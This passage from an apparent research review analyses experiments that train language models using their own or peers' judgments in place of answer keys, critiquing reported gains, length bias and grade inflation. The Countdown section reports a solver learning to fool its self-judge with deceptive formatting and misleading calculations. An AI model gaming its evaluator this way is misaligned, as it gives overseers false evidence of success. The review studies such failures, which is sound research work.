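| Own majority answer | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

Training the smaller solver with the consensus of other models gave most of the improvement on MATH-500 that training with correct answers gave, and three times as much as training with the solver's own majority answers. However, two of those models were 7B mathematics specialists, so some of what the solver learned may have come from their greater ability, which copies of the solver wouldn't have.

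The 7B experiment doesn't repeat the pattern. The solver's own majority was slightly ahead of the consensus reward on MATH-500 and on GPQA (3.3 points to 2.7), although Liu writes that the consensus reward matched or beat it on every benchmark. These differences are too small to matter, since each result comes from one training run. On GSM8K, training on either label-free target beat training on the correct answers, by 2 and 4 points. Unless correct answers are worse for training, variation between runs can be that large, so the 3-point advantage of other models in the first experiment could be partly luck.

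The 7B solver was also a base model, so some of its gain may come from learning the answer format, as Zhang and colleagues found with confidence rewards. When Liu tried the instruction-tuned 7B version, which already scored 76% on MATH-500, no training target improved it, not even the correct answers. The training problems were probably too easy for it.

### Weighting an answer by how well it predicts the group's

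Feng and colleagues train three models together, each from a different company. The models answer a question in turn, and each sees the answers before its own. The last answer, y_N, serves as the group's answer because the model that produces it has seen all the others. The order of the models changes with each pass through the data.

For each earlier answer y_i to question x, the method measures how much that answer helps its own author predict the group's answer:

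r_i = log p(y_N | x, y_i) − log p(y_N | x)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. It is positive if having written y_i makes the model more likely to produce y_N. The method then trains the model to imitate its own answer y_i, with weight

α_i = σ(−r_i / 3)

An answer that makes the group's answer about 20 times more likely has an r_i of 3 and a weight of 0.27. An answer that makes it 20 times less likely has an r_i of −3 and a weight of 0.73.

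The reasoning is that models should change more when their answers fit the group's answer poorly. But the formula seems to reinforce those poorly fitting answers most strongly, because imitating an answer makes it more probable. Training once on each newly sampled answer is roughly equivalent to reinforcement learning with α_i as the reward, and α_i is highest for the answers that predict the group's answer worst.

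Accuracy still improved for all three models on all three sets of maths problems, by an average of 3.0 points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4.3 on school arithmetic. Imitating a solution with the majority answer raised accuracy by about half a point on average. As with CoNL, the models trained on the test problems, though without the answers.

The gains may come from another part of the method. The model that goes last also trains on its own answer, at full weight, after reading its peers' attempts. Over several passes, most models probably go last at least once. Feng and colleagues report no run that weighted all answers equally. Such a run would show whether the mutual information contributes anything.

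They also tested which models are best at choosing among a solver's answers when each answer is scored by the probability the judging model assigns to it. In most cases, another model chose better than the solver. This is weaker evidence for peer judging over self-judging than it seems, because with three candidate judges, two of them peers, a peer would come out best two-thirds of the time by chance.

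### Averaging the scores of three peers

Judges can also score answers against explicit criteria. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained three models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote 15 answers to each question, and all three scored every answer for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained all three models on these pairs. They repeated the process three times.

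The models' average accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose from about 48% to 57%. The model the researchers studied most closely gained most on benchmarks whose training questions were in the method's question pool, but its accuracy on the other 11 still rose by about 7 points on average. The same model reached only 54% when they trained it on the dataset's own answers, which they describe as short and noisy.

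This is good evidence that peers can improve each other without an answer key, but it is less clear that the panel of judges caused the improvement. Leaving out each model's scores of its own answers made little difference. Results were worse when the panel judged answers from only one model, so variety among the solvers seems to have mattered. The published comparison with self-rewarding training doesn't settle this, because that method used 17,000 training pairs and the panel method used 300,000 in its first round alone.

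The panel could also pass on a skill that one member lacked. When the researchers added a fourth model with little training in reading text in images, it learned to do so from the other three. Copies of one model have the same skills, so they have no missing skills to pass on to each other.

### When a second judge makes training worse

*Judging the Judges* trains a 4B base model to answer medical questions, with other models grading the answers against a rubric. It then tests the trained model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where higher scores are better.

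| Judge or judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Average of both | 0.307 |
| Average of both, ignoring strong disagreements | 0.347 |

Averaging Gemini's scores with DeepSeek's lowered performance by about 3 points. Averaging helps when judges make different errors of similar size, but here one judge seems to have been much better than the other.

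The method in the last row ignores an answer if the judges' scores for it are too far apart. It replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. The answer's advantage in GRPO is then zero, so it has no effect on training. Ignoring about 5% of answers this way more than made up for the loss.

The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and adding a second change. Each judge's score was the average of the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, and a judge whose probabilities were more spread out got less weight. Without this change, the same pair scored 0.295 even when disagreements were dropped, compared with 0.338 and 0.339 for the two judges alone. Dropping disagreements is therefore not enough by itself to make a second judge useful.

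The rule's effect also varies suspiciously with the cut-off. On a smaller set of questions, the score was 0.314 with no rule, 0.273 when the rule ignored 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. Random differences between training runs seem a more likely explanation than the cut-off itself, since there is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% of answers should lower the score and ignoring 5% should raise it. The reported error bars don't include those differences, because they cover only the choice of test questions. On GPQA, where the researchers ran each setting five times, the best pair of judges scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

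Dropping disagreements can also remove valuable information. If one judge notices a dangerous error in medical advice and the other misses it, the rule discards the case, as the researchers point out. If both judges miss the error, they agree and training goes ahead.

### When copies can stand in for independent judges

Several copies of one model can average out random errors. A judge that usually spots a wrong sign will sometimes miss it, but one miss is less likely to decide the result when several copies judge the same solution. This is useful because, in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, random errors on individual attempts did more harm than errors that affected a whole group.

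A majority vote among copies of one model can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. In Liu's tests on AIME 2024, the accuracy of a single model's majority answer improved little after about eight samples and reached 43.3% with 32. Four different models reached 70.0% with one answer each. On MATH-500, where a single model was already right most of the time, the two approaches had nearly the same accuracy.

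In a comparison on AIME 2024, Liu found that agreement between copies of one model separated the questions a panel got right from those it got wrong better than agreement between different models did. A training loop could therefore use disagreement between copies to decide which questions to skip, even if the copies add little to the accuracy of each verdict.

CoNL's agents are less independent than Liu's samples. They read each other's solutions before ranking them, and each agent is rewarded for matching the majority's ranking. Agreement can increase because the agents have learned to predict each other, so it becomes weaker evidence of quality as training goes on.

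Researchers with an answer key could have copies of a model judge the same solutions separately and measure how often they are wrong on the same ones. Liu's estimates for solvers were already fairly precise with 200 to 500 questions. Without such a measurement, it is safest to treat copies as repeated readings by one judge. Adding copies makes a correct majority more likely on questions where that judge is usually right, and a wrong majority more likely where it is usually wrong.

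## Training experiments in which one model grades its own answers

In CoNL, four copies of a model do the judging in a conversation. In an older and simpler design, one model writes several answers to a request, grades them and trains on the grades. Researchers have tried this on open-ended requests, where only people or other models can assess the answers, and on puzzles and integrals, where a program can check them.

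### Learning to judge from human rankings

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues started with the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. To teach it to answer and to judge, they prepared two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had written and ranked the responses. One set held 3,200 top-ranked responses for the model to imitate, and the other held 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written grades, so the researchers trained a model on the 3,200 responses, used it to write the grades, and kept those whose scores matched the human rankings.

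Under the grading prompt, a response can earn up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the question's basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and being expertly tailored to the user. None of the points explicitly requires the answer to be correct.

The wording of this prompt greatly affected how well the model judged. Before the model had seen any judging examples, its scores with this prompt put 65.1% of pairs of responses in the same order as people did. With another prompt, which described five levels of quality and asked the same model to pick one, the figure was 26.6%, and the scores correlated negatively with the human rankings.

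After training on both sets of examples, the model went through this loop:

1. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's own instruction-tuned version, writes new requests in the style of Open Assistant.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
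5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new version starts the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. To measure how well the model solves tasks, Yuan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. GPT-4 judges the model's answer to each request against GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins.

| Training so far | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average length, in characters |
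|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One round of DPO | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds of DPO | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

In the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added a third round of DPO, which brought the win rate to 23.0%. The three rounds produced gains of 5.4, 5.1 and 2.5 points, and they expected the gains to stop eventually.

The rise in judging ability was the more surprising result, because the loop contained no further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. But two rounds of self-judging raised agreement with people by only 3.0 points, compared with 13.6 points when the researchers added the judging examples. The test set probably covers only about 190 questions, so the 3.0-point rise could be chance.

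The agreement figures may also overstate how well the model judges answers. After two rounds, the Kendall correlation between the model's rankings and the human ones was 0.324. Without ties, that would mean agreement on about 66% of pairs, not 82%. Many answers probably received equal scores, and the two measures may treat ties differently.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the right format, and when it did, the score was usually 4, so the first round yielded only 541 usable preference pairs. The model still improved, but it ended well behind the version trained with those examples. Training the model to imitate 11,254 of its own answers that had scored 5 out of 5, instead of training it on preference pairs, didn't improve it.

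A later experiment raises doubts about how much a judge learns from this kind of loop. A model trained with DPO can judge answers in two ways, by giving a verdict when prompted or through the implicit reward in DPO's formula. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran such a loop on Mistral-7B and compared the two methods. In all three rounds, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

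Half of those measurements used pairs on which the model had just trained, where the implicit reward usually reproduces the training labels. The prompted judge was therefore contradicting many of its predecessor's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and so disagreed with its earlier mistakes, or may not have improved as expected. Improvement alone is a poor explanation, because two judges that are each right on 70% of pairs, with independent errors, would agree 58% of the time. Agreement of 50% suggests that at least one of them was close to guessing.

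They address this by training the two judges to agree and using only the pairs on which the judges already agree. They report that this improved both the model's judging and its answers, with a 14% improvement in the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

Wu and colleagues thought the original loop levelled off because it didn't train the judge directly. In July 2024 they added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

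They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, but still trained it first on the judging examples from the 2024 experiment. This time the examples hardly improved its judging, raising its agreement with human rankings only from 62.8% to 63.2%. The examples did seem to make it a better solver, since its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 25.5%.

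In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and graded every answer 11 times. To train the judge, the researchers chose, for each request, the answer whose 11 scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, as in CoNL, to score each judgment, and used the best and worst judgments as a preference pair for DPO. The first two rounds trained both the judge and the solver, and the last two trained only the solver.

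The researchers also had to stop the answers from growing. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average length had more than doubled in two rounds, probably because the judge favoured longer answers and DPO passed that preference on to the solver. Wu and colleagues therefore treat answers with similar scores as equally good and choose between them by length:

preferred answer = the shortest with a score of at least (1 − ρ) · highest + ρ · lowest

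rejected answer = the longest with a score of at most (1 − ρ) · lowest + ρ · highest

Suppose the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4. The preferred answer is then the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2. With this rule the average length stayed close to 2,000 characters. When the researchers switched the rule off in the last round, the average rose to about 2,200.

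A comparison run used the same loop but did not train the judge. The table shows the length-controlled win rate and the agreement with human rankings for both versions.

| Stage | Win rate, judge trained | Win rate, judge not trained | Human agreement, judge trained | Human agreement, judge not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
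| Round 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The solver improved a lot in both versions. Its answers were also better than those from a first round in which a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the pairs. That round reached a win rate of only 24.6%, perhaps because the reward model had its own length bias.

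After four rounds, the judge agreed with people almost exactly as often as it had before any training. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose, but it rose almost as much in the version without judge training. When each model chose the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the original model's choice 55.8% of the time, with the final model's 64.5% of the time, and with that of the version without judge training 64.4% of the time.

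Even the 4-point advantage in the final win rate is hard to attribute to the trained judge. The gap was only 0.6 points after round 3 and widened in round 4, when neither version trained its judge. The two versions also used different settings for the length rule. A stricter setting in the last round alone raised the comparison version only to 35.8%, but its earlier rounds had used no length rule except a filter in round 1. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of requests, the final scores were 29.1% for the version with the trained judge and 27.3% for the comparison version, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

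The meta-judge also developed strong biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. Training on its choices then taught the judge to give higher scores, and the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When two judgments gave the same score, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues report that this bias hindered further improvement in round 3.

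Grade inflation makes good and mediocre answers bunch together near the top, because scores can't exceed 5. If every score rose equally, the preference pairs wouldn't change. The judge partly offset the bunching by giving scores of 4.75 or 4.9, although the prompt called for whole points. The problem becomes more serious in longer runs.

When the same model acts as judge and meta-judge, the meta-judge can correct the judge only where the model is better at detecting bad judgments than at making good ones. In this experiment, the meta-judge seems mostly to have favoured judgments that gave high scores.

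### Comparisons in place of judging examples

By late 2025, researchers had a training loop for open-ended tasks that used no examples of judging. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B and gave it only a prompt for comparing two answers. They trained it separately on news summaries, short stories and general questions. They used only the requests from the training datasets, not any reference answers.

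For each request the model writes four answers, which make six pairs. It compares each pair four times, twice in each order. Training then uses GRPO, with one reward for the answers and another for the 24 judgments. The solver's reward is a weighted count of wins:

solver reward = sum over the answer's wins of (length of losing answer ÷ length of winning answer) ÷ (number of pairs × judgments per pair)

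A 300-word answer that beats a 330-word one earns 1.1 for that win, before the division by 24. A win counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. As written, the formula therefore gives zero reward to any answer much longer or shorter than the other three, however good it is.

The judge's reward checks each verdict against the group's overall ranking:

judge reward = sign( solver reward of the preferred answer − solver reward of the other answer )

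A judgment receives a reward of +1 if the answer it prefers also ranks higher overall, −1 if that answer ranks lower, and 0 if the two are tied. This rewards consistency, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the answer with more adjectives would be perfectly consistent. If the answers were equally long, a judge that always chose the first one would receive no reward, because reading each pair in both orders would leave all four answers tied.

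The average judge reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training. Ou and colleagues describe the final value as 80% accuracy in terms of consistency and conclude that the judgments are reliable. But each verdict helps to determine the ranking used to check it, so a judge giving random verdicts would average about 0.29 rather than zero (ignoring the length rule). They also don't compare the verdicts with human preferences, so it is unclear whether the judge became more accurate or just more consistent.

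The solver's results are clearer. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size. The ordinary win rate rose from 55.1% to 69.9%, while the average length fell slightly. GPT-4o also compared the trained model's summaries and stories with the original's. With each tie counted as half a win, the trained model won 62.8% of the time on summaries and 61.5% on stories, although 71% of the story comparisons were ties. A much smaller starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained only 2.8 points on AlpacaEval.

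Ou and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The last two columns show how each reduced version did against the full one, where 50% means they were equally good.

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Summaries, against full version | Stories, against full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SERL | 59.9% | – | – |
| No judge reward | 54.5% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| No solver reward | 51.5% | 32.3% | 39.8% |
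| No reversed order | 54.0% | 42.5% | 48.7% |

Removing the judge reward eliminated more than two-thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval, so a more consistent judge seems to have helped the solver. But training only the judge slightly lowered the win rate. In CoNL, removing the reward for solutions did little harm, but CoNL's accuracy also benefits from revising answers and choosing the best of four, whereas the model in the AlpacaEval experiment gives a single answer.

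Without the length rule, summaries quickly grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000, even though brevity is one of the judging criteria. Prompting the judge to ignore length evidently isn't enough to prevent this growth.

Ou and colleagues also reran the two 2024 methods on Qwen3-8B without their judging examples. The self-rewarding loop ended at 51.2% on AlpacaEval, slightly below the starting model. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.7% after one round but fell to 52.5% by the fourth. These results fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that the loop works poorly without examples, but Ou and colleagues kept the original training settings, which may not suit a newer model. In a simpler method, the model compared two of its own answers using SERL's prompt and trained on the result with DPO. It reached 54.1%, close to Meta-Rewarding's best score, and GPT-4o judged its stories as good as SERL's.

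### Self-judged puzzles with a hidden answer key

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown puzzles and integrals, using a method since renamed RLSR. The judge was a fixed copy of the starting model. It saw the problem and the final answer, but not the working, which might sway its verdicts. It replied "correct" or "incorrect", and GRPO used these verdicts as rewards. The researchers withheld the correct answers from training and used them to measure the judge's errors directly.

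In a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. The judge has to check that the arithmetic is correct and that the expression uses only the allowed numbers. Simonds and colleagues wrote four versions of the judging prompt, ranging from a simple question to explicit instructions for checking.

Early in training, the judge rejected almost all wrong answers with each of the four prompts. With three of them, the solver then learned to fool the judge through deceptive formatting, misleading calculations and similar tricks. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, and its rewards agreed less with the true results. Its Youden's J with these three prompts started high and then fell, even though its weights did not change.

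When the judge was given the most explicit prompt, the solver improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the answers, and the two training curves looked alike. This is some of the best evidence that a model's own verdicts can replace an answer key, at least where checking takes a line or two of arithmetic.

But the answer key still contributed to the result. Simonds and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly to reduce the number of wrong answers that the judge accepted, which they could count only because they had a program to check the answers. A researcher without such a program would see the judge's rewards rise and have no easy way to tell a sound prompt from one that the solver had learned to exploit.

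On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, which gives a J of about 0.8. The theory predicts that training will work with such a judge, and it did. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose slowly over time, as one would expect if the solver was learning to give wrong answers that the judge would accept.

Simonds and colleagues then had the model write 9,000 practice integrals as well as solve and judge them. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, reached 43%, an improvement of 8% over the starting model and just above GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, and the practice integrals seem to have been variants of them, so this is weaker evidence than the Countdown result. The score then levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the judge being frozen.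 Experiments comparing frozen and trained judges can test this explanation.

They also used GPT-4o to judge a stronger solver, a 7B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Training raised that solver's exam score from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. This shows that a judge can be useful on problems it can't solve, though the experiment didn't involve self-judging. Integrals suit this approach unusually well because an answer that can take ingenuity to find can be checked by differentiating it. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the small Qwen judge, and the wording of its prompt mattered less.

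### What each starting model needed

| Experiment | Starting model | Help with judging | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, base | 1,630 examples based on human rankings | Human rankings |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Examples from the same source | Human rankings and GPT-4 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A prompt for each task | Its own consistency |
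| Simonds and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | A prompt, revised with an answer key | A program |

Judging examples seem to have become unnecessary between 2024 and 2025, probably in large part because the starting models were better. The same kind of examples raised agreement with people by 13.6 points for a newly trained Llama 2 and by 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests differed somewhat, but ordinary instruction tuning seems to have already taught the later model most of what the examples could teach it. Human judgments were still part of the process, but they may have entered earlier, when the developers tuned the model.

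The judging format also changed, from scores to comparisons. The 2024 loops had the model score each answer out of five, and a model without examples tends to give nearly everything a 4, which leaves few pairs to learn from. Comparing two answers always produces a winner. However, Ou and colleagues changed the judging format, the training algorithm and the starting model at once, so their results can't show which change made the examples unnecessary.

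Pang and colleagues already used the prompt-only approach in 2023, with models whose judgments were often worse than always giving the same answer. A prompt can also contain a lot of human guidance. SERL's prompt for judging stories lists five groups of criteria from a published rubric for assessing creative writing. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Simonds and colleagues, the choice of prompt determined whether the judge was useful, and the researchers needed human rankings or an answer key to find that out.

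### When another model marks the results

Three of the four experiments measured solving ability mainly by having GPT-4 or a closely related model choose the better answer. Because this evaluator is a different model from the judge used in training, the solver can't learn its biases directly. But language models have many biases in common, including one toward longer answers. If the training judge rewards a feature that the evaluator also favors, the win rate rises whether or not people would find the answers more useful.

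Yuan and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because the model got worse on seven of nine benchmarks with an answer key even as its win rate on AlpacaEval doubled. Two rounds of DPO lowered its accuracy on school maths from 60.3% to 57.7%, and on trivia from 35.5% to 31.9%. They point out that the training requests had little to do with these benchmarks, and that some of the benchmarks measure how a model completes a text rather than how it answers a request. Still, the model's win rate clearly didn't rise because it knew more.

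Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Each later version had a larger advantage over a model trained only on the 3,200 responses. This suggests that the model was improving, but the test was small and the judges had a stake in the outcome. They also used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of training, so the process didn't rely entirely on the model's own grades.

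In SERL, the training judge and the test evaluator are even more alike. When the model judged its own answers to general questions, it used a prompt almost identical to the one AlpacaEval gives GPT-4. For summaries and stories, GPT-4o's published assessments follow the same criteria as the training judge. The model was therefore trained to meet much the same criteria it was tested on. Ou and colleagues show that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o give similar verdicts, but two models from one company, applying the same criteria, could easily make the same mistakes.

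One of their examples contains such a mistake. The task was to summarise a report of a goalless football match between Arsenal and Chelsea. SERL's summary mentions a "need for summer transfers", but the report mentions only "work to do in the summer". GPT-4o counted the transfers in favour of the summary's factual accuracy and declared the summary the winner.

A single error like this doesn't show how often such errors occur. Measuring that requires a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, which Simonds and colleagues had for Countdown. If they had measured progress with a language model that could be exploited in the same ways as their judge, the three failed runs might have looked like successes.

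## Whether training the judge improves the solver

The third premise of self-judging is that improving either solving or judging improves the other. In the solver–verifier gap model, a solver can surpass its starting judge only if the judge improves too, and Simonds and colleagues attributed their solver's plateau to their frozen judge. A direct test would compare two training runs that differ only in whether the judge learns. Several recent experiments come close to this comparison, but most of the stronger results come from experiments that used an answer key or a larger model to train the judge.

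### The same loop with a frozen and a trained judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. In its training loop, a Challenger writes requests, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores each answer between 0 and 1. GRPO trains the Solver to get high scores and the Challenger to write requests on which the Solver scores low, with penalties for repetitive or malformed requests. Each iteration trains the Challenger for 5 steps, the Solver for 15 and the Judge for 8.

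J-Zero's Judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a number without written reasoning. J-Zero tests whether training a judge inside the loop helps, but it isn't strictly self-judging, because the Judge isn't a copy of the Solver.

Training the Judge on its own scores could reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead train it on two kinds of pair, and assume they know which answer is better from how each one came about:

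- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same request, because only the Solver has trained to answer requests.
- An answer built from subtasks counts as better than the Solver's direct answer. The Challenger splits the request into three to five subtasks, the Solver completes each one, and the Challenger combines the results.

In the frozen version, the Judge keeps its starting weights and the rest of the loop stays the same. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on checkable tasks (maths, general reasoning and instruction following) and on open-ended tasks, where other language models mark the answers.

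| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Judge frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The versions with a frozen Judge and a trained Judge perform similarly for three iterations. The frozen version then levels off, while the trained one keeps improving through the tenth iteration and finishes 1.7 points higher on checkable tasks and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones. Training the Judge seems to help, but the frozen version still achieves about 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones.

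The researchers stopped each run when either benchmark average began to fall, and kept the last checkpoint before the decline. Without an answer key, it would be harder to know when to stop.

### Why the two versions parted

Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver reached the limit of what the frozen Judge could tell apart. But they don't measure the frozen Judge's accuracy on the later answers, and their check of the training labels suggests another explanation.

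Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two answers in each training pair. In the first iteration, it agreed with 87.9% of the labels that ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, but with only 21.1% of those that ranked the answer built from subtasks higher. The Judge trained on equal numbers of both, so only about 55% of its labels were right, judging by Claude's comparisons. Apparently, a weak Solver also does badly on the subtasks, and combining its poor answers makes the result worse. Claude's agreement with the subtask labels passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%. The trained Judge pulled ahead at about the time its labels became reliable, which could explain the timing even if the frozen Judge had not reached any limit.

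A test with a smaller Judge also fits poorly with the idea that the Judge's ability limits the Solver. When the Judge was a 3-billion-parameter version of the same reward model, training it raised the final scores by 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones. But on open-ended tasks, the Solver scored 3.2 points higher with the frozen small Judge than with the frozen large one. The small Judge may suit those tasks better, or scores may vary this much between runs. If scores do vary this much, the 4.4-point advantage of training the large Judge is less certain.

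The full method's gains also depended on the starting model. It gained 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 11.2 on open-ended ones when training started from the Qwen base model, but only 1.9 and 0.4 when it started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some of the base model's gain probably came from learning to follow instructions, since its AlpacaEval score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. Chu and colleagues report no frozen-judge run for the Llama model, so their evidence that training the Judge helps comes entirely from a base model.

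### Instruction-tuned models that improve with a frozen judge

In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with a judge that never changed. The judge, the solver and a challenger start as copies of one model. The challenger writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. The judge reads the article, writes a rubric for the task, and grades the solver's answers against it. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information.

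The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, which GPT-5.4-mini marked.

| Starting model | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

All three models in SCOPE improved in every iteration, so a solver can make substantial progress without a better judge. This is consistent with J-Zero, because SCOPE trained the solver for 60 steps and J-Zero's frozen Judge kept pace for about 45. All three models also gained the least in the third iteration.

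The judge and solver start as the same model, but the judge has an advantage here because it is given the source article. A self-judge given only the question and the answer lacks this advantage.

Kwan and colleagues didn't train the judge, but they replaced it with smaller and larger models for one iteration. Grading the answers with a 4B or 32B model instead of the 8B copy changed the average score by at most 0.7 points. The choice of rubric writer mattered more. A 4B model lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32B model raised it by only 0.5. The 4B model often left names, dates and amounts out of its rubrics, so almost any answer on the right topic could satisfy them. Once the rubric is specific, a better grader seems to add little, at least this early in training.

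Training with the frozen judge did need safeguards. Without a penalty for long answers, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 32.8 in the third iteration, well below its starting score. Without checks on the challenger's tasks, it fell to 37.4. Neither version had shown signs of trouble through the second iteration.

Freezing the challenger after the first iteration also left the solver with a final score of 40.5 instead of 43.1, because the tasks became too easy. So when a solver stops improving, the cause may be a lack of useful tasks rather than a judge that is too weak.

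### A judge rewarded only for its format

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to propose questions, answer them and judge both. All three roles train together and update the same weights. The judge's reward depends only on whether it writes its score in the right format, so a judge that gave every answer a correctly formatted 10 out of 10 would earn the full reward. The reward is 1 for exactly one score in the required tags, 0.5 for more than one, and 0 otherwise.

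Training nevertheless raised average accuracy on 22 benchmarks from 55.3% to 59.9%. When the researchers switched off the judge's training, the average reached only 57.2%. They conclude that each role's training is necessary, but a format reward seems unlikely to make the verdicts more accurate. It may help by reducing the number of scores the program can't read, since the program replaces those with a neutral score from which the solver learns nothing.

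Another run makes even this explanation doubtful. Removing the format reward lowered the average only to 59.4%. If that run removed it for the judge as well, the judge had no reward left to learn from, and the average should have fallen about as far as it did when the judge's training was switched off. That drop, to 57.2%, may therefore be due largely to chance. Switching off the solver's training lowered the average about as much, to 57.8%, and two versions of the full method that differed only in how the proposer used example questions scored 57.1% and 58.2%.

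### From judging to solving, and back

Training a model only to judge solutions tests directly whether learning to judge also improves its solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and a program labels each one right or wrong using the answer key. The model then judges whether a solution is correct, and is trained with GRPO using a reward for verdicts that match the label. The researchers balance the right and wrong solutions in each batch so that the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

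They compared this with ordinary training on solving and with three ways of combining the two. "Mixed" training covers both tasks in every step. "Judging first" means 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving. "Alternating" training adds a judging phase after every few solving steps. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Solving only | Judging only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
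|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B model's solutions averaged about 1,150 tokens after judge training and 4,460 after solver training.

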